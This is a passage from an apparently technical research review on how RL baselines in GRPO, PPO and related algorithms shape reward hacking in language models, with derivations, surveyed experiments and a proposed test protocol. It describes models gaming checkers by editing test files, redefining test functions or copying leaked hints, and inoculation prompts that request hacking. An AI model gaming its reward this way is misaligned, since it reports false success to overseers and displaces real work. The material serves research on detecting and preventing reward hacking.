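The probability of a correct response is $p(1-q)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change, this probability changes at the rate $(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$. The first term is the correctness gained as more responses pass, and the second is the correctness lost as passing responses shift towards hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that a run contains two points between which reward rises and correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

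$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

In the early state of the three-outcome policy, the loss is 0.009 and the gain is 0.023, so correctness rises. In the late state, the loss is 0.0062 and the gain is only 0.0016, so correctness falls. The pass rate is still rising, so a training chart of the reward alone would not show this fall.

Their second result explains what moves the hacked share. Let $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_S$ and $\bar s_F$ be the average log-probability gradients of hacks, correct responses and rejected responses. The log-odds of the hacked share change at the rate

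$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H - \bar s_S)^\top(\bar s_S - \bar s_F) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_S\rVert^2\Big],$$

so the hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. The second term is the **hack bias**. It is never negative, and for given gradients it increases with the hacked share, because hacks then supply more of the reward gradient. The first term is **correctness-to-hack leakage**. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses, and it can be negative.

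In the three-outcome policy, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is $2q$. The hacked share therefore grows only if it is above one half, which agrees with the ratio formula above. Reinforcing honest successes makes hacks less likely in this policy because each outcome has its own logit.

Shared weights can remove that protection. Suppose a policy has a single weight that controls how often its programs open the test file. Failed programs never open it, honest successes open it once to check the required format, and hacks open it twice. The leakage is +1 and the hack bias is $q$, so the hacked share grows no matter how rare hacks are at the start. Reinforcing honest successes makes the model open the test file more often, which favors hacks because they open it the most. In a real model, the average gradients change as the weights do, so the condition can hold at one point in training and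 fail later.

Random checking errors are less dangerous than a reliable hack. Rad and colleagues consider a checker that wrongly passes every kind of bad answer at the same rate. In their analysis, if the checker passes correct answers more often than bad ones, bad answers die out, and the errors only slow this down. If it passes bad answers more often, training makes the model worse. When they added such errors while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, training switched from raising accuracy to lowering it at about the predicted error level.

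This result gives little reassurance about hacks. In the late state, the checker passes every honest success and 89% of wrong answers, counting hacks as wrong. The model could still learn to answer correctly if the checker's errors were spread evenly across wrong answers. But the errors all fall on one behaviour, which the model can learn to repeat, so wrong answers become more common.

### Where the cancellation fails in practice

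The calculations so far use exact averages and very small steps. Real training uses a few rollouts at a time, and most implementations also change the formula.

**Small samples.** A finite group does not bias the average update when the algorithm only subtracts the mean. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives an example with groups of three, in which the reward is 1 for agreeing with the majority answer. Without a baseline, the average update comes entirely from groups in which all three answers agree. With the group mean as the baseline, it comes entirely from split groups, but the two average updates differ only by a constant factor. Similarly, when an honest success gets zero advantage among seven hacks, other groups make up for it, so there is no net loss of learning.

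A single group can still be misleading. In the previous section's group of six hacks, one honest success and one honest failure, the honest success has an advantage of +0.125. But if the policy is in the late state, a small step on this group changes the honest success's log-probability at a rate of −0.05. With seven hacks, one failure and no honest success, the rate is −0.077.

These differences between groups add random movement to the run, which Rad and colleagues calculate shrinks with the square root of the group size. Under a natural gradient, this movement could eliminate honest successes even though the average update preserves their ratio to hacks. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out the same weakness for correct solutions in general. Rare behaviour is especially at risk. If 1% of rollouts are honest successes, 92% of groups of eight contain none, and Lochab and colleagues note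 that a solution this rare is unlikely to recover.

The baseline does affect how much updates vary at random. In the late state, hacks raise the group mean to 0.9, and a one-rollout update has a variance of 0.106. If the baseline were the honest rollouts' mean of 0.5, the variance would be 0.070. This is a valid argument for a lower baseline, but it concerns the noise in the updates, not their average direction.

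Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the average direction of the update on a single prompt when rewards are pass-or-fail. The identity in the previous section gives the update as $\sigma(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. The rollouts that pass are a random sample of the policy's passing outputs, however many there are, so the average of $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is the same in every mixed group, and $\sigma$ affects only the length of the step.

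Across prompts, the division gives extra weight to those with extreme pass rates. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates that it raises these prompts' share of the gradient on Big-Math from 13.9% to 24.7%. When a very high pass rate comes mostly from hacks, the division gives more influence to a prompt on which honest successes are becoming less common relative to hacks. With more than two reward levels, the division can also change which behaviour the update favours on a single prompt, as Bottman and Oblomkov predicted for bluffs.

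*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni et al., 2026) shows that GRPO can bias the update on text that rollouts share at the start, because it divides each rollout's loss by its length. If all eight rollouts share an opening, it should get no net push, because their advantages add up to zero. Suppose the six hacks in the group above are 100 tokens long and the two honest attempts are 400. Dividing each advantage by length makes the sum +0.0056, so the update reinforces the opening simply because the hacks are shorter. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by length.

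Clipping in PPO and GRPO removes a token's contribution to the gradient once its importance ratio has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours. The limit is above 1 for a positive advantage and below 1 for a negative one, so hacks can change which limit applies to an honest rollout by changing the sign of its advantage. The baseline's contributions then no longer cancel exactly, because clipping removes some of them and keeps others.

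Clipping should have a modest effect in ordinary training. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. Rad and colleagues show that when steps are small, clipping changes the average direction only to second order in the step size. But clipping may not stop the weights from moving when it should. Fontana and colleagues prove that AdamW, the usual optimiser, can carry the weights further past the limit after the gradient has fallen to zero, because it also follows a running average of earlier gradients.

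When an algorithm updates repeatedly on the same rollouts, the policy after the first step is no longer the one that generated them. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) show in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that if the algorithm doesn't correct for this, a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the one that generated the rollouts, and a negative baseline pulls it back. The effect is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge.

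Suppose the policy generated its rollouts in the late state, and several updates have since moved its probabilities to 0.84 for hacks, 0.09 for honest successes and 0.07 for failures. Fresh rollouts would now change the log-probability of an honest success at an average rate of −0.039. Reusing the old rollouts without importance weights gives −0.052 with a baseline of 0.9, and −0.036 with a baseline of 0.5, the mean reward of the honest rollouts. Here the higher baseline speeds up the loss of honest behaviour, making it about a third faster than with fresh rollouts. Exact importance weights would remove the difference, and GRPO's clipped token-level ratios remove part of it.

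### Early commitment and the path of a run

Each update also changes which rollouts the policy will generate next, so two baselines with the same average update can lead to different policies, as *Beyond Variance Reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) showed. When the baseline is low, most sampled actions have a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat them. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat recent actions, which slows learning but keeps alternatives available.

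They tested this on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, using a natural gradient and a starting policy that strongly favoured the worst action. They calculated the baseline that gives updates the lowest variance, then added ½ to it or subtracted ½ from it. The two shifted baselines give updates with equal variance, so variance cannot explain any difference between their results. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some of the 15 with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7. Some runs with the lowest-variance baseline also moved towards the 0.7 action, while runs that used the policy's expected reward as the baseline reached the best one.

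Chung and colleagues also proved that, in a three-action problem, the lowest-variance baseline can lead to permanent failure with positive probability, while another baseline with higher variance always succeeds. The successful baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, so sampling the second-best action makes the policy less likely to choose it again. They saw a similar pattern in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Policies with low baselines lost their randomness sooner and tended to get stuck, and with the lowest baseline the agent ended up reaching no goal.

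These results weaken the case for taking hacks out of the baseline. In the late state, lowering the baseline from 0.9 to 0.5 for every rollout reduces the variance, but it also raises a hack's advantage from +0.1 to +0.5. Because the policy samples hacks 80% of the time, this could make it converge on hacking sooner in a run with few rollouts per step. By the same reasoning, the higher group mean that hacks produce may slow that convergence.

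Avoiding early commitment does not necessarily keep a policy honest, because it helps the policy find the action with the highest reward, which may be the hack. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that a natural gradient method with the expected reward as its baseline converges to the highest-reward action with probability 1, because the baseline makes the updates less aggressive. If a hack earns more than every honest attempt, the theorem guarantees convergence to the hack, and an early commitment to honest work would be better. The theorem assumes a single highest-reward action, so it does not cover hacks that earn the same as honest successes.

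The theory's setting also differs from language-model training, since it involves natural gradients and policies with a separate parameter for each action. For ordinary gradients with two actions, Chung and colleagues prove convergence to the better action, but they found that a run with a negative baseline can stay near the worse one for a long time.

Language models show a related loss of variety. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied training runs on mathematics problems in which accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They define a strategy as a set of rollouts that training tends to reinforce or discourage together, and they detect strategies from the dot products of the rollouts' log-probability gradients. On MATH-500 problems, these dot products were much larger between rollouts that used the same solution method than between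 rollouts that used different ones.

Huang and colleagues prove that, if accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, GRPO and two of its variants will, with high probability, put nearly all the probability for a prompt on one strategy. The proof assumes a small learning rate, long rollouts and fresh samples at every step. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to maintain a given accuracy. Together, these results imply that accuracy must eventually collapse, as it did in their runs on two model families. A penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the collapse.

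The experiments did not involve reward hacking. The theorem does not identify which strategy will survive, so if a hack and an honest solution count as separate strategies, either could be the one that survives. The runs also cannot show how much the baseline contributed, because GRPO and both variants subtract the group mean.

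## What training runs show, and how to test the baseline's part

Researchers studying reward hacking usually give a model a loophole they control, so they can check in which rewarded rollouts the model really did the task. In several such experiments, honest successes fell as hacks spread, though none was designed to test the baseline.

### Correct answers can vanish without a negative advantage

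Moya and colleagues tested their theory of the hacked share on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gives a table that maps the digits 1 and 2 to pairs of digits, and the model must use it to convert six digits into a string of twelve. The checker tests only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right two digits but has an error earlier, so a model that copies the hint passes without solving the task. Correct answers and copied hints both earn a reward of 1, and answers with the wrong ending earn 0.

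The model was first fine-tuned on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and wrong answers, and then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds. Each round used two prompts with eight rollouts each, so a run needed only 320 rollouts. The table gives results on test prompts for two starting mixtures. The results after training are averages over five seeds.

| Share of wrong answers in the starting mixture | Stage | Passes the checker | Correct | Hacks |
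|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| 40% | After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| 40% | After GRPO with an audit correction | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| 20% | Before reinforcement learning | 80.5% | 31.2% | 49.2% |
| 20% | After GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| 20% | After GRPO with an audit correction | 99.4% | 98.1% | 1.2% |

Correct answers could not have a negative advantage in these runs, because a pass earned the highest reward available. They still nearly disappeared, just as honest successes became rarer in the three-outcome policy once hacks were much more common. Hacks also outnumbered correct answers at the start of these runs, so the runs don't show what would happen if honest successes began in the majority.

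By the end, the model had little chance of recovering. If every prompt had a pass rate of 99.4%, about 95% of groups of eight would contain only passes and so produce no update.

Moya and colleagues also simulated much smaller policies that choose from a fixed list of responses. When hacks made up 10% of passing responses at the start, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Like the theory, these simulations had no baseline, so correctness can fall this way without one. A baseline might still make the decline worse.

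The audit correction also gives some evidence about the language model. An audit reveals whether a passing response is correct. The training code uses the audits to estimate the direction in weight space that makes hacks more likely. It then removes the part of that direction that would change the pass rate and subtracts the rest from the GRPO step. GRPO still compares every rollout with a group mean that includes the hacks. Even so, the share of correct answers rose to 97.2%, and to 95.2% when each passing response had a one-in-four chance of being audited. Without the removal step, the share reached a similar level, 98.4%, but more slowly.

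So honest behaviour can take over while hacks remain in the baseline, if training has some other information about correctness. The baseline may still have had a harmful effect, which the corrections could have outweighed because each was at least as large as the GRPO step.

### Hacking displaces honest work

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the arithmetic environment that Li, Wang and colleagues later used. The model receives a puzzle file and a test file, and it can edit both. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. The reward combined passing the test with a basic formatting reward. They also recorded whether each answer solved the original puzzle, but kept this "true reward" out of training. They do not state how many seeds they used.

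Six of the models improved at the real task without learning to hack. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and their true reward levelled off as hacking began.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. In two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, hacking reached 80% to 90% of rollouts during training and true reward dropped. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked.

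They describe the drop as unlearning, in which hacking displaces real reasoning. But some of the drop would occur even if the model were as good at the puzzle as before, because a model that hacks in 85% of its rollouts can solve the puzzle honestly in at most 15% of them. The fall in true reward therefore doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to solve the puzzle or just tries less often.

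Two of their other experiments changed the outcome without changing the baseline rule. In the first, they removed the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data and ran the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any of their conditions for this model.

In the second, they lowered the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Hacking fell below 20% and true reward recovered, and larger penalties worked better. The three-outcome policy behaves similarly. In its late state, the log-probability of an honest success falls at a rate of 0.046 when a hack earns 1, but rises at 0.002 when a hack earns 0.75 and at 0.05 when it earns 0.5. Hacks still count towards the mean in all three cases.

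### Problem difficulty and group size

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The model could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. They used 16 prompts per GRPO step, 16 rollouts per prompt and ten seeds per experiment. In runs without a monitor to penalise hacks, easier problems made hacking less common.

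The reward and the baseline could each explain this finding equally well. The environment gives 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. Wong and colleagues put the solve rate at about 35% when hacking breaks out. If every program compiles, an honest attempt then earns 1.55 points on average, 1.95 less than the 3.5 a hack earns. At a solve rate of 70%, the gap would be 0.9. Hacks raise the baseline by this gap times their share of the group. Easier problems therefore reduce both the extra reward for hacking and the amount by which hacks raise the baseline, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

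*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest set of runs, with 325 runs and more than 19 million rollouts. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems with two different loopholes. They used 33 training recipes, which differ in model size, learning rate, order of problems and number of rollouts per prompt (16 to 64). They recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

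A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. More rollouts per prompt made hacking start earlier, and moving from easy problems to hard ones made it worse.

The baseline does not easily explain the effect of group size, because hacks do not raise the group mean more in a larger group. It is more likely that larger groups find rare hacks sooner. If 1% of rollouts hack, a group of 16 contains at least one hack about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47%. Larger groups also make updates less noisy, which may help a model learn anything faster, including hacks.

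The effect of problem order may have the same cause as the effect of difficulty. When a run ends with hard problems, honest attempts seldom pass at that stage, so hacking can increase reward the most there. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

Deng and colleagues used their data to build a simulator that tracks how often each prompt produces a correct answer, a hack or something else. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict when hacking would begin in eight new recipes for the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when they used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others. They also used the simulator to find problem orders that let training run 96.6% longer before hacking began.

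The simulator does not represent the baseline separately. Its fitted parameters would include any effect the baseline had in the runs used to fit them, so the simulator's accuracy is not evidence that the baseline is unimportant.

### No direct test of the baseline

None of these experiments changed only the baseline. They therefore don't show that the baseline causes honest successes to fall during hacking, because the reward alone can produce the same fall.

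Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, gave models mathematics problems with the answer disguised as a problem number, or with a checker that accepted any negative number. They trained with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the leave-one-out mean, and also report results for GRPO, which uses the group mean. Their main measure was how early in its reasoning a model could give an answer that earns the reward, and it followed the same trend under both algorithms. But the two means give advantages that differ only by a constant factor, and both include the hacks, so this comparison cannot show what would happen if the hacks were left out of the baseline.

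Tian and colleagues reduced the influence of suspect rewards on the baseline, and their method improved independently judged quality in a medical reasoning task. The method also shrinks the advantages when rewards look unreliable, so either change could have caused the improvement. Chung and colleagues isolated the baseline's effect, but their experiments didn't involve reward hacking or language models.

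None of these studies compares PPO with GRPO under equal conditions either. Such a comparison would change more than the baseline's value, because PPO's critic predicts a separate baseline for each token and must learn to do so during the run. If one algorithm led to less hacking, researchers would need further experiments to find out why.

### Labelling and logging the rollouts

A direct test can begin with rollouts from an ordinary training run. For each rollout, the training code should save the text, the reward, the group, the probability when it was sampled, and the model checkpoint that produced it.

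The first step is to label each rollout as a hack, an honest success or an honest failure. The labels need a source of information separate from the training records. Moya and colleagues prove that everything the training process records, including rewards, probabilities and gradients, would look the same whether or not some passing responses were hacks.

In Countdown-Code, a hack has to edit the puzzle or the test, so comparing the files before and after catches it. Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one to see whether the model still solved the problem. For loopholes in the checker, they rescored the responses with a checker without the loophole.

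A program that passes the training tests but fails hidden ones may have an ordinary bug rather than a hack. Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a LeetCode solution that handles overlapping time intervals wrongly but passes because no visible test contains an overlap. Such a rollout is rewarded despite being wrong, and it raises the baseline as much as a hack would. It should have its own label, such as "accidental pass", so that ordinary bugs don't inflate the number of hacks.

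Automatic judges also make mistakes. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to identify hacks in two other coding benchmarks and compared its labels with human labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

If careful labelling takes too much work, a random sample is enough to estimate averages. Moya and colleagues audited each passing response with probability one quarter and counted each hack they found as four, which gives the right total on average. This took 72 audits per run instead of 293.

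The next step is to log four numbers for each class at every training step: its rollout count, mean reward, mean advantage and share of rollouts with a negative advantage. In Moya and colleagues' runs, that share would have been zero for correct answers throughout. It can be above zero when the reward adds other terms to correctness, as *GDEPO* (2026) proves.

These logs show how far hacks move the baseline, but not whether that movement affects learning. An honest success loses just as much advantage when the other passes in its group are honest.

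### Recomputing the update under another baseline

Researchers can also use saved rollouts to calculate what the update would have been with a different baseline. Two useful alternatives to the usual mean are the average reward of the other honest rollouts in the group and a fixed number chosen beforehand. Neither depends on the rollout being judged, so both meet Williams's condition, as long as the labels of the other rollouts don't depend on it either. If a group has no other honest rollouts, researchers can use the fixed number.

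The test should subtract the same new baseline from every rollout's reward, including the rewards for hacks. If hacks had a higher baseline than honest rollouts, the difference would act as a penalty on hacking, and the test would no longer isolate the baseline's effect.

It should also use each group's actual rewards, not averages over the run, especially if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov show why in their study of bluffing. Suppose the model bluffs equally often on every problem. With mean-centred advantages, the reward at which training favours honest attempts over bluffs depends only on the average success rate of honest attempts. With division, that reward also depends on group size, how often the model bluffs and how much success rates vary between problems, so two datasets with the same average success rate can give different results.

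Comparing baselines requires many groups, because a difference that appears in a few groups can disappear in the average. One group sampled from the late state of the three-outcome policy has six hacks, one honest success and one honest failure. With the leave-one-out mean, this group lowers the log-probability of an honest success at a rate of 0.057. With a lower, fixed baseline of 0.5, the rate is about half that, 0.028. Averaged over many groups, both baselines give a rate of 0.046.

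To make this comparison in a language model, one needs the direction in weight space that makes honest successes more likely. Let $S_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ is an honest success and 0 otherwise, let $\bar S_{-i}$ be the average of this label over the other rollouts in the group, and let $s_i$ be the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. An estimate of the direction from one group is

$$\hat g_S = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \big(S_i - \bar S_{-i}\big)\, s_i .$$

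Moya and colleagues use the same formula with hacks in place of honest successes. They calculate it for an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and keep the rest of the model fixed. This keeps the gradients small enough to handle. Averaging over many groups gives a more reliable direction.

A small update $u$ changes the probability of an honest success by about $\hat g_S^\top u$. Now let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the updates that baselines $b^A$ and $b^B$ give on the same $N$ rollouts. Leaving out the learning rate, the difference in their effects is

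$$\hat g_S^\top (u_A - u_B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(b^B_i - b^A_i\big)\, \hat g_S^\top s_i .$$

The rewards cancel, so only the baselines contribute to this number. If the current policy generated the rollouts and both baselines are valid, its average should be zero. The direction $\hat g_S$ should come from a separate set of rollouts. Otherwise, the same chance variation enters both factors and can make the product differ from zero even when the baseline has no effect.

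The three-outcome policy gives an idea of how many rollouts this takes. In the late state, with fixed baselines of 0.9 and 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to a tenth of the total effect after about 2,100 rollouts, or 265 groups of eight, though a language model could need many more.

The calculation is worth doing twice. The first version should only subtract the baseline from the reward, which checks that the labels and code are right. The second should use the training code's real update, including its clipping, division by length or standard deviation, and reuse of rollouts. If the difference is close to zero in the first version but clearly not in the second, one of these features lets the baseline change the average direction of training. Switching them off one at a time will identify which one.

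The same method can show which rollouts cause a loss of honest successes. Adding up the contributions of hacks, honest successes and failures separately gives a breakdown like the earlier one for the three-outcome policy. The size of each contribution depends on the baseline, so a large contribution from failures does not by itself show that the baseline is harmful.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the wider question of why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures behind these changes. The framework is meant to let researchers compare and test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative, and to find the pressures that make misaligned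 traits spread. Researchers could use either hacking or honest success as the trait. To answer the question about baselines, they would have to measure the baseline's contribution separately from the reward's.

### Matched training runs

The results of Chung and colleagues suggest that a low baseline might make the model settle on hacking early. Testing whether a baseline has this effect requires complete training runs, because a gradient comparison describes only one checkpoint. The runs need to start from the same model and use the same rewards, prompts, group size and optimiser settings, with only the baseline changed.

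Three versions of the run would be enough for a first test:

- The first uses the leave-one-out mean of all rollouts.
- The second subtracts the mean of the other honest rollouts from every reward.
- The third uses the same baseline as the first but gives a hack the reward of a failure.

The third version shows how much difference a repaired reward makes, which gives a scale for judging the effect of the baseline.

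Using the same random seed in each version makes the first batch identical, but the runs drift apart once their updates differ. Each version therefore needs many seeds. Deng and colleagues found a 23.5% error when predicting from five real runs, which shows how much the onset of hacking varies by chance. Even ten seeds may be too few. If all ten runs hacked with one baseline and six of ten hacked with the other, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.087, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

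Changing the baseline can also change the typical size of an update. A model trained with smaller updates may start hacking later only because it learns everything more slowly. Plotting the share of honest successes against reward, as well as against training steps, helps detect this. If two runs have the same share whenever their rewards are equal, the baseline has probably changed only the speed of training.

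Finally, the trained models should attempt the task with the loophole closed, which is how Wong and colleagues measure performance. A model that solves as many problems as before still has the ability and had only stopped using it. If models trained with one baseline do worse on this test than those trained with another, the first baseline has reduced their ability.

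## Setting baselines when rollouts come from different policies or prompts

A group can mix rollouts from different sources, such as four from a prompt that asks the model to hack and four from the ordinary prompt. Each rollout's source is set before sampling, so the training code can give each source its own baseline without classifying what the model did. Whether it should use separate baselines depends on the importance weights and on the prompt used for training.

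### With full importance weights

Let source $k$ have behaviour policy $\mu_k$ and a constant baseline $b_k$. The full importance weight of a rollout is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu_k(y \mid x)$, calculated over its whole text. The baseline's average contribution to the update is then

$$-b_k\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_k}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu_k(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -b_k \sum_{y \in S_k} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -b_k\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(S_k \mid x),$$

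where $S_k$ is the set of rollouts that the source can produce. If $S_k$ includes everything the current policy can produce, its probability is always 1 and the gradient is zero. The average update is then the same whether the sources share a baseline or have their own.

The condition on $S_k$ is called coverage. A source that produces only hacks does not meet it, and a positive baseline on that source makes hacks less likely. A hacking prompt may technically meet the condition, because a language model gives nearly every text some probability. But if the prompt almost never produces honest work, the cancellation appears only after a huge number of samples.

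When coverage holds, the mean reward under the source prompt is a valid baseline, but it can give the update a higher variance than other baselines would. Suppose that under the ordinary prompt the current policy hacks 2% of the time, succeeds honestly 28% of the time and fails 70% of the time. Hacks and honest successes both earn 1 and failures earn 0, so the expected reward is 0.3. The rollouts come from a source prompt that permits hacking and gives 50% hacks, 25% honest successes and 25% failures, for a mean of 0.75. The importance weights are then 0.04 for hacks, 1.12 for honest successes and 2.8 for failures. In the three-outcome softmax policy, the variance of a weighted one-rollout update is 0.123 with the source's mean as the baseline and 0.103 with the current policy's mean of 0.3. The minimum variance is 0.079, at a baseline of about 0.49.

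Full weights are hard to use on long texts because they multiply one ratio per token. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% less likely under the current policy than under the source, the rollout's weight is about 0.00004. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) notes that the variance typically grows exponentially with length. PPO and GRPO instead weight each token by its own ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a biased approximation.

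Le Roux and colleagues tested full weights on Llama 3 8B, using a fixed set of the model's own answers to grade-school math problems. At first, full weights worked as well as their own method. They then raised the share of wrong answers to 60% and loosened the limit on gradient size. By the end of training, 31% of the reasoning from the model with full weights was bad, up from 12% before training.

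### Without the weights

If the algorithm leaves out the importance weights, the baseline's average contribution becomes

$$-b_k\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_k}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b_k\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_k \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the current policy is from the source. Training follows this gradient uphill, so raising a source's baseline pushes the policy away from that source's rollouts. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ has the same effect as adding supervised fine-tuning on all of the source's rollouts, good or bad, with weight $\delta$. Cao and colleagues also use this decomposition.

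The average advantage of rollouts from one source is their mean reward minus their baseline. Suppose half the rollouts are prompted hacks that all earn 1, and the other half come from the ordinary prompt and average 0.3. A shared baseline of 0.65 gives the hacks an average advantage of +0.35 and the ordinary rollouts −0.35. Separate baselines of 1 and 0.3 give both halves an average advantage of zero.

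If the algorithm trains on all of these rollouts under the ordinary prompt, the −0.35 has no average effect on the first update, because the current policy generated those rollouts under that same prompt. The +0.35, however, amounts to fine-tuning the model on hacks. With separate baselines, the prompted hacks contribute nothing to the update, while ordinary rollouts get +0.7 if they pass and −0.3 if they fail.

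The table shows how fast the log-probabilities would change for the policy above, which hacks 2% of the time under the ordinary prompt.

| Baseline | Advantage of a prompted hack | Change in hacks | Change in honest successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each source | 0 | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| 0.65 for both | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.19 |
| 0.3 for both, the mean of the ordinary rollouts | +0.7 | +0.59 | +0.24 |
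| 0 for both | +1 | +0.82 | +0.28 |
| 0.65 for both, with full importance weights | +0.35, multiplied by 0.02 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Without importance weights, all three shared baselines make hacks grow faster than honest successes. Lower baselines make this worse because they train the model to imitate the prompted hacks more strongly.

Another way to see the difference is to write the group-relative update as a sum over pairs of rollouts, as Yao and colleagues do in their derivation. With $s_i$ for the log-probability gradient of rollout $i$,

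$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, s_i = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j).$$

A shared mean compares prompted hacks with ordinary rollouts, and each comparison favours the rollout that earned more. Separate means compare rollouts only with others from the same source. A shared mean therefore makes sense if the model should learn from the difference in reward between sources. It usually should when a programmer's solution is grouped with failed attempts, but not when the developers requested the hacks.

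### When training keeps the prompt that permitted hacking

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that permits or requests hacking during training, then removes it afterwards. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes several hacks, asks the model to use them whenever it can, and calls this helpful, aligned behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the method ties the unwanted behaviour to an instruction that the model will not see in normal use.

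The evidence that this works is mixed. During training, Khalifa and colleagues told two Qwen models how to override the test in Countdown-Code. The models hacked in nearly 100% of rollouts with the instruction and almost never without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a weaker effect on coding tasks. After training with a prompt that encouraged hacking, the model still hacked in 23.3% of attempts under the default prompt (standard deviation 17.4 points) and more often under the three other prompts tested.

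In this method, the algorithm trains on each rollout under the same prompt that produced it, including the added instruction. The data are therefore on-policy, and each instruction can have its own constant baseline without importance weights, because the baseline's contribution to the update averages to zero. This average is zero for every weight in the model, so it cannot alter behaviour under other prompts either. A shared baseline is equally valid, provided it does not depend on the rollout being judged. In a group with equal numbers of prompted hacks and ordinary rollouts, the average advantages of +0.35 and −0.35 would then, on average, do no harm to honest behaviour.

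Separate baselines don't always reduce the variance. In the three-outcome policy with an expected reward of 0.3, the variance of an ordinary rollout's update is 0.081 with the policy's own mean as the baseline and 0.006 with the shared baseline of 0.65. As in Dayan's two-output case, the best baseline is high when success is rare. If the policy instead succeeded honestly 68% of the time and hacked 2%, the variance would be 0.069 with its own mean of 0.7 and 0.124 with a shared mean of 0.85.

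In practice, the inoculated rollouts may also stop providing any signal. If 99% of them hack and earn the same reward, 92% of groups of eight contain only hacks, so all their advantages are zero. Adding ordinary rollouts to the group and using a shared mean would give the hacks non-zero advantages again, but on average this would only add noise. The model would learn to do the task from the ordinary rollouts, and the inoculation prompt offers no protection if those start to hack.

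### When training changes the prompt

Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, generates rollouts under one prompt and trains on them under another. For example, the rollouts can come from a prompt that forbids hacking, and training can then pair them with a prompt that permits it. The aim is for the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

Changing the prompt makes these rollouts off-policy. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, observed a similar shift when they gave a model the beginning of an expert's solution and let it finish. The text the model wrote had a much lower average probability under the current policy than its ordinary rollouts.

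Suppose the discouraging prompt produces 2% hacks, 28% honest successes and 70% failures, while the permissive prompt produces 60% hacks, 12% honest successes and 28% failures. The next table shows how rollouts from the first prompt would change the log-probabilities under the second.

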